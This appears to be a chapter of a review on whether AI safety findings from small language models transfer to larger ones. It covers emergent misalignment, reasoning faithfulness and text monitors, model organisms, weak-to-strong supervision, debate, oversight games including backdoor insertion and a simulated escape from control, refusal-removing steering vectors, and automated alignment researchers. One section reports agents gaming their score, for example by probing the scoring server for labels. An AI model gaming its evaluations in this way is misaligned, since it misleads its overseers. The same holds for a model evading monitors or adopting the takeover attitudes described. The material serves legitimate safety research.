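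Several of these trends reversed in a larger model. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) at Google ran the eleven tasks on PaLM models with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The largest had used about five times as much training compute as any model in the original contest. Performance kept falling with size on only four tasks, fell and then recovered on six, and rose throughout on one. They tentatively suggest that small models guess because they can do neither the real task nor an easier distractor task, medium-sized models do the distractor task instead of the real one, and large models can ignore the distractor. The recovery was often incomplete. On the copying task, for example, the largest model still did about as badly as the smallest, or worse.

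A trend can also reverse for the worse. Performance first improved with model size and then declined on a prompt-injection task, which tests whether a model obeys an order to ignore any instructions that appear later in the text. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that even the direction of a trend in small models may not hold in larger ones. For a team with a fixed budget, a failure that grows between 1 and 60 billion parameters may not need a remedy at 500 billion, and one that shrinks over that range may come back.

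The PaLM experiments also tested two remedies. A single worked example in the prompt made the four remaining declines level off or turn upward at the largest size. When the example also included step-by-step reasoning, models with 8 billion parameters or more improved on almost every task. The 1-billion-parameter model did worse on several, which Wei and colleagues attribute to its limited ability to reason in steps. Testing only at that size could easily have ruled out a remedy that worked on the larger models.

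### Emergent misalignment at different sizes

Small models can reproduce some failures, though how well they do so depends on the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave disturbing answers to unrelated questions, such as saying it wanted to harm people and take over the world. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as teaching material. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment, where "emergent" means that the bad behaviour spreads beyond the training examples, not that it appears suddenly at some model size.

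Later that year, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues reported the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. They trained the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of extreme sports. Such data seem to cause more misalignment than code does. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), wrong advice in areas from law to car maintenance misaligned GPT-4o more than insecure code did.

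Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for the effect in 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. Each copy completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and an AI judge scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. Subtracting one copy's average score from the other's cancels out any damage that fine-tuning itself might do. They repeated the experiment with a second random seed.

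| Model | Parameters | Drop in alignment score, first seed | Drop, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The other seven models, with up to 120 billion parameters, did not show the effect. With GPT-4o included, the correlation between the drop and model size was 0.67, mostly because of the models above 200 billion parameters. The trend may even reverse at the sizes most outside researchers can afford. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study by Dickson and colleagues in which larger models were somewhat less misaligned across the range from 1 to 32 billion parameters, though the result was not statistically significant.

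When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 became misaligned, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90. The choice of data therefore probably explains much of the apparent conflict with Turner and colleagues' result. However, the medical data overlap with the test's questions about safety and harm, so some of the measured misalignment may come from ordinary learning from the examples rather than a wider change in behaviour.

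*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found no clear relationship between size and susceptibility among eight open models. Gemma-3-4B scored 0.217 for susceptibility and Qwen3-8B 0.236, while Qwen3-32B scored 0.197 and Qwen3.8-27B only 0.001. The last model may have scored so low because the fine-tuning technique, which trains a small set of added weights, had little effect on it. Size appears to be one of several influences, and the strongest evidence for its effect comes from a handful of very large models.

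Low rates of misalignment in small models are also hard to interpret. *Position* (2026) reports that after models were fine-tuned on harmless data about aesthetic and scatological preferences, 5.9% and 4.5% of their coherent answers counted as misaligned. These rates are similar to the 4% that another group found after training on malicious code. A remedy that removes a 5% rate may therefore only be correcting a side effect of unusual training data. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports on six models with 8 or 9 billion parameters that were trained on a mix of Turner and colleagues' datasets and ordinary chat data. Only one showed significant emergent misalignment, at a rate of 18%.

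Schreiber and Goldstein's remedy is to stop fine-tuning early. They saved checkpoints during training and looked for the last one with no significant misalignment. In five of the seven affected runs on code, the model had by then learned at least 90% of the coding task, so stopping there would have preserved most of the learning and avoided significant misalignment, though a smaller effect may still have been present. All seven runs used models with 30 billion parameters or more. On smaller models, a team could not have compared early stopping with any other remedy, because code training produced no misalignment to prevent.

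The team could have switched to medical data to produce the failure in a small model, but early stopping would then have looked ineffective. On those data, models became misaligned after learning, on average, only 39% of the task, and Schreiber and Goldstein found no safe checkpoint that kept 90% of it. Even a clear result for a remedy on a substitute failure may not hold for the failure the team cares about.

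### Does written reasoning match the computation?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers hope to catch dangerous plans by reading it. This works only if the text is faithful, meaning it reflects the process that produces the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, though not completely faithful.

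Evidence on how model size affects faithfulness is conflicting. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites one study in which faithfulness rose with size up to about 13 billion parameters and then fell, and another in which larger models were generally more faithful.

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) compared DeepSeek's R1 with smaller models distilled from it, which had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The paper used probes to predict each model's final answer from its activations at each point in the written reasoning. On MMLU questions, the probes predicted the answer more accurately at the start of the reasoning in larger models. A monitor given only the text lagged behind the probes, but less so in smaller models. Larger models thus seem more likely to write out reasoning when their answer is already determined, probably because they can answer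 more of the questions without working them out. A team that developed a text monitor on the 1.5-billion-parameter model could therefore overestimate how much the monitor would catch in R1.

Comparisons across developers found no such pattern. In *Lie to Me* (2026), the number of parameters a model uses for each token explained only 7% of the variation in faithfulness among 12 reasoning models. Two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0% for faithfulness. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) also found that size did not predict faithfulness, and that the best predictor was whether a model had learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

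These results may be compatible. The distilled models had similar training, which made an effect of size easier to detect. Models from different developers differ in so many ways that differences in training could easily hide that effect. The studies also measured faithfulness differently. For this failure, a small model trained in the same way as the target model may be a better stand-in than a larger one trained differently.

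### Training the failure into a small model

Researchers have reported some kinds of strategic behaviour during training mainly in more capable models. Teams that can't afford to work on those models can instead build and study a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to show a failure.

The team fine-tunes a model on data that produce the failure, checks that it appears, applies a remedy and measures the failure again. If the failure should occur only after a certain trigger, the team also checks that it does not occur without the trigger. Fine-tuning makes an otherwise rare failure frequent enough to measure. Three such models in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), trained on medical, financial and sports advice, gave misaligned answers 27 to 35% of the time, so a remedy that halved the rate would be easy to notice.

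Researchers who build a model organism also know which failure to look for. Africa and Mani (2026) point out in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* that when misalignment arises by itself, the ground truth is often unknown and other influences are hard to control. At the UK AI Security Institute, they built 108 organisms from seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each organism had one of four failures, including reward hacking, emergent misalignment and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's wrong answer to a mathematics problem). They then applied seven forms of consistency training, which teaches a model to give similar outputs when the prompt or the sampling procedure varies.

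Consistency training usually reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, but all seven forms made sycophancy worse more often than better. Testing only one of these failures would have given a misleading picture of the method. Africa and Mani had enough compute for only one seed at 70 billion parameters, compared with five for the smaller models, so their evidence is weaker at that size. Even when the same failure is installed in models of two sizes, a remedy may not work at both.

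Fine-tuning the model organisms on their own answers, without selecting for consistency, accounted for much of the reduction in the less stable failures. An installed failure may be so shallow that almost any further training weakens it. Researchers who test a remedy on a model organism therefore need a control that gets the same amount of ordinary training, or they may credit the remedy with an effect that any fine-tuning would have had.

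How researchers build a model organism can also change their conclusions. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) propose in *How to train your model organism* that an organism should show the intended behaviour, keep its general abilities, and otherwise write and process text much as the original model does. They re-examined 80 published 2-billion-parameter organisms, each trained to follow a hidden decision rule. The organisms scored 86% as high as the original model on chat quality but only 47% as high on natural reasoning. Retraining them with DPO, the preference method from the previous section, restored much of both.

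This damage matters when organisms serve as a test for inspection methods. Among 19 organisms with 1 billion parameters, a simple tool for reading activations revealed the installed behaviour better when the organism had kept more of its general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A team could thus reject a good tool because it had tried it on a badly built organism. Wang and colleagues recommend DPO over imitation training, followed by averaging the organism's weights with the original ones:

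final weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × organism's weights.

A lower q restores more of the original model but weakens the failure, so researchers have to choose a compromise between 0 and 1.

Even a well-built organism can only show whether a remedy removes a failure whose origin is known. A model might learn to cheat during long reinforcement learning because cheating earned reward, while an organism might learn it from written examples. The two could behave identically in a test and still respond differently to the same remedy. Emergent misalignment is somewhat closer to the natural case, because researchers supply only the narrow training and the broader bad behaviour follows without examples. Africa and Mani's sycophancy organisms are similar. They were trained only on conversations in which the model confirmed a user's correct answer, but they went on to confirm wrong answers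 too.

Wang and colleagues compare their model organisms with the original models, which never had the failure. A more direct test would start with a failure that arose naturally, such as an open model's tendency to flatter users, and train the same tendency into a model without it. Researchers would then apply several remedies to both models and check whether the remedies ranked in the same order. Nobody seems to have done this yet, although it would not require a frontier-scale training run.

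## Oversight and interpretability methods developed on small models

Testing an oversight method meant for models more capable than people requires two models, with the weaker one standing in for the human who oversees the stronger one. A single small model isn't enough, because people can still check most of what it does. The results transfer only if the relationship between the two models stays similar as both grow.

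### Weak supervisors and strong students

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) introduced the best-known version of this setup. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct labels for a task, had it label new examples, and then fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. If the larger model learned to copy the smaller one perfectly, it would repeat all its mistakes. They hoped that the larger model had already learned how to do the task during pretraining, so that the labels only had to indicate which task was meant.

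Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (trained strong score − weak score) / (strong score with correct labels − weak score).

The trained strong score is the strong model's score after training on the weak labels. If the weak supervisor scores 60%, and the strong model scores 72% after training on the supervisor's labels and 80% after training on correct labels, the PGR is (72 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.6.

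Because PGR is a ratio, it can fall even when the student improves. If a larger student scores 74% with the same weak labels and 95% with correct ones, its PGR is 14/35, or 0.4. PGR is also very noisy when the weak score is close to the ceiling. With a weak score of 60% and a ceiling of 62%, a one-point error in the student's score changes the PGR by 0.5.

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest with about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. The students beat their supervisors in almost every combination, but the share of the performance gap they recovered depended heavily on the task.

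| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | As the student grows | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks (yes-or-no classification) | above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | rises | rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps | falls | training through models of intermediate size |
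| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | stays low | first training the student on the text of the conversations |

The benefit of the remedy for the language tasks depends on scale. Burns and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradict the weak labels. With small students, this did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. A team that compared the two methods only on small students would have chosen plain fine-tuning and missed this gain.

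Burns and colleagues checked their results against the correct labels many times while they developed their methods, which could make the methods they chose look better than they are (the winner's curse). However, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of this process until the end. The gain with GPT-4, the largest student, is therefore better evidence of transfer to a larger model than most alignment methods have. The direction of the effect was the same at nearly every supervisor and student size, but its magnitude and the ranking of the two training methods changed.

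Reward modelling is the task closest to current practice, since preference training depends on it, and it had the worst results. First training the student on the text of all the answers, without the preferences, raised PGR by roughly 0.1 to 0.2. Also stopping the training at the best moment brought PGR to between 0.3 and 0.4, but the researchers needed the correct labels to find that moment, and nobody would have those in practice. They did not train a model against these reward models, so it is unclear how well the students' judgements would stay accurate under optimization.

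The poor result doesn't seem to be specific to OpenAI's models or data. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent a week tuning four earlier methods by hand on public preference data. They used a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion, and their best PGR was 0.23.

### Can a weak model take the place of a person?

Burns and colleagues named two ways in which their experiments may be too optimistic about humans supervising stronger systems. One is that a future model trained on human text will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say, errors included, whereas nobody pretrained GPT-4 to predict a smaller model's errors. In the experiments, larger students agreed less with their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did. That trend could well reverse with human supervisors, because a larger model may predict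 human mistakes better.

The other is that the strong model has already seen the performance that the researchers want to draw out, because its pretraining text contains many human answers to questions like those in the tests. A model that is better than any human at something won't have read examples of performance at that level. As a first check, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise newer models that had learned from pictures without labels, and the newer models still did much better than AlexNet. They also suggested having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise current models, to see whether human errors lead to similar results.

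Theory gives some idea of where the method will fail. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's error and traces the main limits to the training objective and to the weak model, which must be accurate and well calibrated. It also warns against training the student too long on weak labels. Burns and colleagues had already observed this problem in reward modelling, where the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data when the gap between the models was large.

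As with other small experiments, a failure here is more informative than a pass. If a training method can't stop a strong model from copying the errors of a weak model that supervises it, the method is unlikely to work with a human supervisor, whose errors are easier to copy.

### Debate with weaker judges

An overseer can try to produce better labels with help from other models, instead of relying on the student to generalize well from bad ones. Researchers call this scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment in which human participants chatted with an unreliable model while working on difficult tasks. The participants did substantially better than the model alone and better than they did without it.

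In debate, the best-studied scheme, two models argue before a judge who is weaker than they are. A false claim should be easier to reject once an opponent has pointed out its flaw. In experiments, debate helped judges who could not see the passage a question was about, partly because the debaters quoted the evidence to them. When judges could see everything, the gains were smaller or absent, including in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), which used weak models as judges and left a comparison with human judges to later work.

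*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigates the reason. In its version of debate, one model solves a problem and argues for its solution, then the same model acts as a critic and agrees or disagrees. A weaker model judges whether the solution is right. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge hears only the defence. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, whose solutions the researchers could check automatically.

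They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge recognises correct solutions and how well it recognises incorrect ones. If 70% of the solutions are correct, a judge that approves every solution has 70% accuracy but a macro-F1 of 41%.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points |
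| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairs without a gain, critic and judge were about equally good at this. Those judges also checked solutions much less often after receiving a critique, and they reported the critic's objection as an opinion instead of testing it. The difference in problem-solving ability doesn't explain the results. In the first two pairs, the debater solved about 9 percentage points more problems than the judge, yet debate helped one judge a great deal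 and the other hardly at all.

Where debate worked, judges' approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many correct ones as before. If the verdicts serve as rewards, this is more useful than rejecting fewer correct solutions, because approving a wrong solution trains the model to repeat it. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds made no measurable difference. A team can therefore test the scheme with a single critique and save the compute that further rounds would use.

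A team that could run only the 35-billion and 4-billion-parameter Qwen models would have concluded that debate doesn't work. The same 35-billion-parameter model gained 14 points when it judged a larger debater (7.3 with a simpler prompt), so even the direction of the effect did not transfer between these pairs. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The three pairs that gained were also the most capable, so the results can't fully separate the effect of the critic's advantage from that of general ability.

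### Why the gap may matter more than size

If the relationship between the two models decides the outcome, a pair of small models might predict how a pair of large ones will behave, provided the gap between them is similar. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, worked out when this should be true. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to defeat it, and they give both sides Elo ratings, as chess federations do for players. The overseer's chance of winning is

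1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

where D is the opponent's rating in that game minus the overseer's. With equal ratings the chance is 50%. It is 24% when the opponent is 200 points ahead and 9% when it is 400 points ahead.

Each model also has a general rating, taken from a public site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Engels and colleagues assume that a model's rating in a game stays flat while the model is too weak to play, then rises in a straight line with its general rating, and levels off once it can't play any better. Suppose the overseer's general rating is g and the opponent's is g + gap. On the rising part of both lines,

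D = constant + (opponent's slope × gap) + (opponent's slope − overseer's slope) × g.

If the slopes are equal, the last term disappears and the overseer's chance of winning depends only on the gap. Two weak models 400 points apart are then a fair substitute for two strong models 400 points apart. If the opponent's slope is 1 and the overseer's is 0.5, D grows by 200 points when both general ratings rise by 400. An overseer that won 24% of games before the rise would win 9% after it, although the gap had not changed. An experiment on small models would then overestimate the overseer's chance of winning with larger models.

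Engels and colleagues measured the slopes in four games and found they were seldom equal. In one game, a model hides a backdoor (code that makes a program fail on an input the attacker has chosen) and the overseer has to spot it. Attackers gained more from general ability than overseers did, because stronger attackers more often wrote backdoors that worked, and their working backdoors were no harder to spot. In a party game about finding a hidden traitor, overseers gained more than deceivers.

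In debate, judges with more general ability did better on three of the four question sets, while the debaters' ratings stayed flat. When the debater's slope is zero, the formula depends only on the judge's ability, not on the gap between judge and debater. On the fourth set, BoolQ, better judges hardly did better either. Elasky and colleagues' results look different, but they let debaters choose their own positions and compared the critic and the judge specifically on their skill at checking answers. The gap that matters is probably the one in the skill the task requires, which a general rating measures only roughly.

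The formula also shows when it helps to proceed in steps, with each model overseeing a slightly stronger one that then becomes the next overseer. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If the two sides are evenly matched at equal general ability, with slopes of 1, overseeing a model 400 points stronger succeeds 9% of the time in one step, but only 6% (0.24 × 0.24) in two steps of 200 points. If the game favours the overseer by 400 points, one step succeeds 50% of the time and two steps 58%. The extra step therefore helps only in games that favour the overseer. Burns and colleagues also found that the benefit depended on the task. Training through intermediate models helped with chess, made little difference on the language tasks and did nothing for reward modelling.

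With the best number of steps in each game, Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight across a 400-point gap succeeds 13.5% of the time in the traitor game, 10.0% with backdoors, 9.4% in a simulated escape from a company's control, and 51.7% in debate. The debate figure is close to chance, since a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The estimates assume that the fitted lines continue without levelling off, and the deceptive models were only following instructions to deceive, so the results are more useful for comparing the structures of the games than as forecasts.

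Testing an oversight method on one pair of small models can't show whether the overseer or its opponent gains more as both improve. It seems wise to test the method on several pairs, some with the same gap between overseer and opponent at different sizes, and some with different gaps at the same size.

### Sparse autoencoders, from one layer to a production model

An overseer who could read a model's activations would depend less on the model's outputs. But this is hard because single neurons rarely have one meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023), describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. It can do so because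 only a few concepts are relevant to any piece of text.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It is a second, much simpler network that rewrites each set of activations x as a sum of features:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction in the space of activations, each f is how strongly that feature is active on the current text, and b is a constant. There are more features than neurons, so many different sums would fit. To choose among them, training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total of the f values, which pushes most of them to zero. Researchers then look at the text that activates each feature and try to name it.

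In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues studied a language model with one layer and 512 neurons, which they considered about the simplest that nobody understood. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on activations from 8 billion points in text, and examined one with 4,096 features in detail. Individual features responded to DNA sequences, legal language, web requests or Hebrew text, and were easier to interpret than the neurons. They also looked for a metric that would show whether an autoencoder was working, as test loss does for a language model, but found none that was satisfactory.

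Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied the technique to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was selling at the time. The three autoencoders, trained on the model's middle layer, had 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Many features were again readable, and some concerned security flaws in code, deception, flattery or biological weapons.

This showed that the technique still runs at scale, which had been in serious doubt for a method demonstrated on a one-layer model. Whether the features are useful at that scale remained open. *Scaling Monosemanticity* cautions against reading much into the existence of such features, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. For example, a feature that responds to deception may be active whenever the model processes a detective story.

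To find out whether features help, researchers have to test them on a practical task against the simplest alternative. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) did this for probes under four conditions in which readable features might be expected to help: few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. The autoencoders gave no convincing advantage over ordinary methods. They looked promising at first for finding misleading patterns and poor-quality data, but simple baselines, once built, did about as well. The researchers do not rule out other uses.

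*SAFER* (2025) describes one such use, on reward models. The method feeds the reward model pairs of safe and unsafe answers, finds the features whose activity differs most between the preferred and the rejected answer, and has GPT-4o rate how relevant each is to safety. Researchers can then use the top-rated features to find preference data that would make the reward model less safe, or to remove bad examples. This is closer to a practical safety task than listing interesting features is, but a team would still want to know whether a plain probe on the same activations could select the data equally well.

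As of 2026, autoencoders work on large models as well as small ones, in the sense that they produce features people can read. Their usefulness has less support because nobody had established it on the small model. The 2023 experiment could hardly have tested it, since a one-layer model does very little that a safety team would want to detect. Teams deciding whether to spend compute on a very large autoencoder should ask for a result that compares an autoencoder with a well-tuned probe on their own task. A medium-sized model that shows the behaviour in question is probably large enough for that comparison.

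### Moving a steering direction between sizes

Researchers can also use a readable direction to change a model's behaviour. They collect activations on two sets of prompts, subtract one average from the other, and add the resulting steering vector to the model's activations as it generates text. For example, subtracting the average for harmful requests from the average for harmless ones gives a vector that makes a model stop refusing harmful requests.

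Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, tested whether a direction found in a small model also works in a larger one. The two models have activations of different lengths (2,304 and 3,584 numbers), so the direction can't simply be copied. The researchers ran the same 10 million tokens of text through both and fitted a linear map that predicts the large model's activations from the small model's:

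large activation ≈ A × small activation + p.

They then applied the map to the small model's steering vector. They tried only one pair of model sizes, Gemma-2 2B and 9B.

The mapped direction removed refusals in the larger model about as well as one computed there directly, although each point on the curve is based on only 15 answers. On 13 sets of multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model would rather work unobserved, the larger model's preferences under the two directions had correlations between 0.73 and 0.98. These correlations are weaker evidence than the refusal test because both sets of answers come from the same 9-billion-parameter model on the same questions, so with weak steering they would correlate strongly even if the mapped direction did nothing.

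For refusals, the effect thus kept its direction and approximate size across a less than fivefold increase in model size. Bello and colleagues say it is unclear whether a model with 100 million parameters could steer one with 70 billion. They also mention concurrent work by Oozeer and colleagues, who reported mixed or negative results for linear maps and mostly used a nonlinear one.

The map saves little compute if a team wants only a few directions. Computing the refusal direction directly took 256 prompts, while fitting the map required running 10 million tokens through the large model. The map would save more compute if a team had to search through very many candidate directions and could run that search on the small model.

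Bello and colleagues also propose a more ambitious use of the map, which they did not test. To screen alignment methods at small scale, a team would train a small model with a new dataset or algorithm, measure how its activations changed, and use the map to estimate the improvement in a large model without training it. Success with steering is little evidence that this would work, because steering adds one fixed direction to every token, whereas training can change a model differently on every input.

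## Alignment training methods found on small models and retried on larger ones

Few teams have published results from trying a training method on a larger model after it looked good on a small one. The closest examples are three cases from 2026, and in two of them AI agents found the methods. An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an agent that proposes a method, trains a model with it, receives a score and tries again. Such agents can test hundreds of ideas in a few days, which makes it more likely that a method will score well by chance, so how the researchers check the results matters a lot.

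### Nine agents and two small models

Wen and colleagues gave nine AARs, all running on Claude Opus 4.6, the weak-to-strong problem from the previous section and the same two models that the researchers had used in their own hand-tuned attempts. The models had 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, small enough for each fine-tuning run to take less than two hours. In the main task, the models predicted which of two chat answers people preferred. The agents worked separately but shared findings and code, and an outside server scored their predictions by performance gap recovered (PGR).

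After five days, or about 800 hours of work across the nine agents, the best AAR method reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with the researchers' 0.23. The search cost about $18,000 in compute and model use. Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that agents without these suggestions soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the researchers' score.

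The 0.97 is probably too high, because the agents could submit unlimited predictions and keep the best score. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set part of the search. They therefore tried the two most successful methods on mathematics and code, where the models had to judge whether a solution was correct. They allowed new hyperparameters but no changes to the methods. The best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code. It relied heavily on the answers the strong model gave before training, which were much worse for code.

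The models were the same size in all these tests. A method can therefore fail on new data even when scale doesn't change, because those data lack the signal it uses.

### How the agents gamed the score

Some agents raised their PGR without having the strong model learn from the weak one. On mathematics, the most frequent answer to a problem was usually correct, so one agent ignored the weak model and told the strong one to choose that answer. On code, agents grouped the solutions by which language model had probably written them and worked out which groups contained more correct ones. They also wrote tests and ran the code. Agents also extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing a single prediction and checking whether the PGR went up, which meant the new prediction was right. They did this for the five questions they were least sure about.

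In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, used the one with the best score to train the next generation, and repeated the process. Each round could raise the score by luck without improving the method. Limiting submissions prevented such tricks only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of searching. According to Anthropic, the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that used hacks, but none of the researchers had predicted these hacks.

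Testing on different data did not always expose the shortcuts either. On mathematics and code, methods that relied on patterns in the data also scored well on test questions from another source, presumably because the same patterns held there. Retesting on a larger model would not have helped, because a larger model could use those patterns just as well. Wen and colleagues therefore ran the search on chat preferences, where they had found the scoring harder to game, and recommend checking the best-performing methods on entirely new datasets.

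People may also struggle to spot such problems by reading the agents' work. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a set of three case studies from Arcadia Impact, reports that one run produces a couple of hundred code submissions full of jargon, and that researchers who look through them often get the wrong impression. Agents in the case studies sometimes cheated openly when told to raise a score, and it was hard to predict when they would.

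### One trial on Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues then tried one of the AAR methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system and a production dataset of preferences between chat answers. Their best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

The two accounts of this trial differ on which method the researchers used. According to Anthropic's summary, it was the agents' most effective method. According to the technical post, it was the "EM posterior" method, which had reached a PGR of 0.78 on the small models, compared with 0.97 for the best method. The technical post is more reliable because it names the method and explains what went wrong, so the trial doesn't show that the best method failed at scale.

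The EM posterior method tries to correct the weak model's labels for each pair of answers before the strong model trains on those labels. EM stands for expectation-maximization, a procedure that alternates between estimating unknown labels and refitting a model to those estimates.

1. The untrained strong model has to reply "A" or "B". The difference between the log-probabilities of the two replies is its margin, which measures how strongly it prefers A. The method asks with several wordings and with the answers in both orders.
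2. The method estimates how often the weak model errs on pairs like this one. It has no correct labels, so it looks for the error rates that best explain the weak labels, given the weak model's confidence and the strong model's margins.
3. Bayes' rule combines the two opinions into a probability that A is better.
4. The strong model trains on these probabilities. Its new predictions then serve to re-estimate the error rates and the probabilities, and the method goes through this cycle twice.

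If the weak model has chosen A, the third step is

odds that A is better = strong model's odds for A × (chance of the weak model choosing A when A is better) / (chance of it choosing A when B is better).

Suppose the weak model is right 70% of the time, whichever answer is better. The last fraction is then 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. The table shows the corrected label for three margins, using invented numbers.

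| Strong model's margin for A | Its own probability for A | Probability for A after adding the weak label |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 24% |
| −0.1 | 48% | 68% |
| 0 | 50% | 70% |

A margin of −2 from the strong model is enough to override the weak label, but a margin of −0.1 has almost the same effect as a margin of zero, so the student trains on little more than the original weak labels.

On Anthropic's production data, the margins were too weak to correct many labels. A more capable model does not necessarily have larger margins, because production comparisons may be between two good answers with no obvious winner. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit the model's knowledge. They asked only for a one-token reply. They did not have the model generate reasoning first, nor did they compare the probabilities it gave to longer continuations.

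One null result like this is weak evidence about transfer in general. The trial covered one method, and the model, the data and the training system all changed at once. To separate these causes, researchers could run the method on the small models with the production data, and on Sonnet 4 with the public data. If it failed on the small models with the production data, the data would probably be the cause. The method could also have a small benefit that the trial was too noisy to detect.

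A search on small models can also miss methods that would work on larger ones. In this study, methods based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the small models' limited abilities, so these methods might still work on larger models.

### Ten failures, one score each

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AARs a broader task. For each of ten alignment failures, such as deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to search for a training method that reduced it. The agents trained open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues call these small models the "target models", although the methods were later applied to larger ones.

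Every failure had three to five benchmarks. On each one, the score was the share of the gap to perfection that a method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gaps, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. If the score on any one benchmark doesn't improve, the geometric mean is zero. The rule therefore favours methods that work on every benchmark over methods that do very well on a few.

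Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, so 150 methods need only about 75 GPU-hours. The time limit also affects which methods can win, and reinforcement learning was rare among the proposals because it takes too long. Most methods used ordinary fine-tuning or preference training, usually with some answers written by the small model itself. A monitoring model checked the code beforehand and rejected any method that trained on benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

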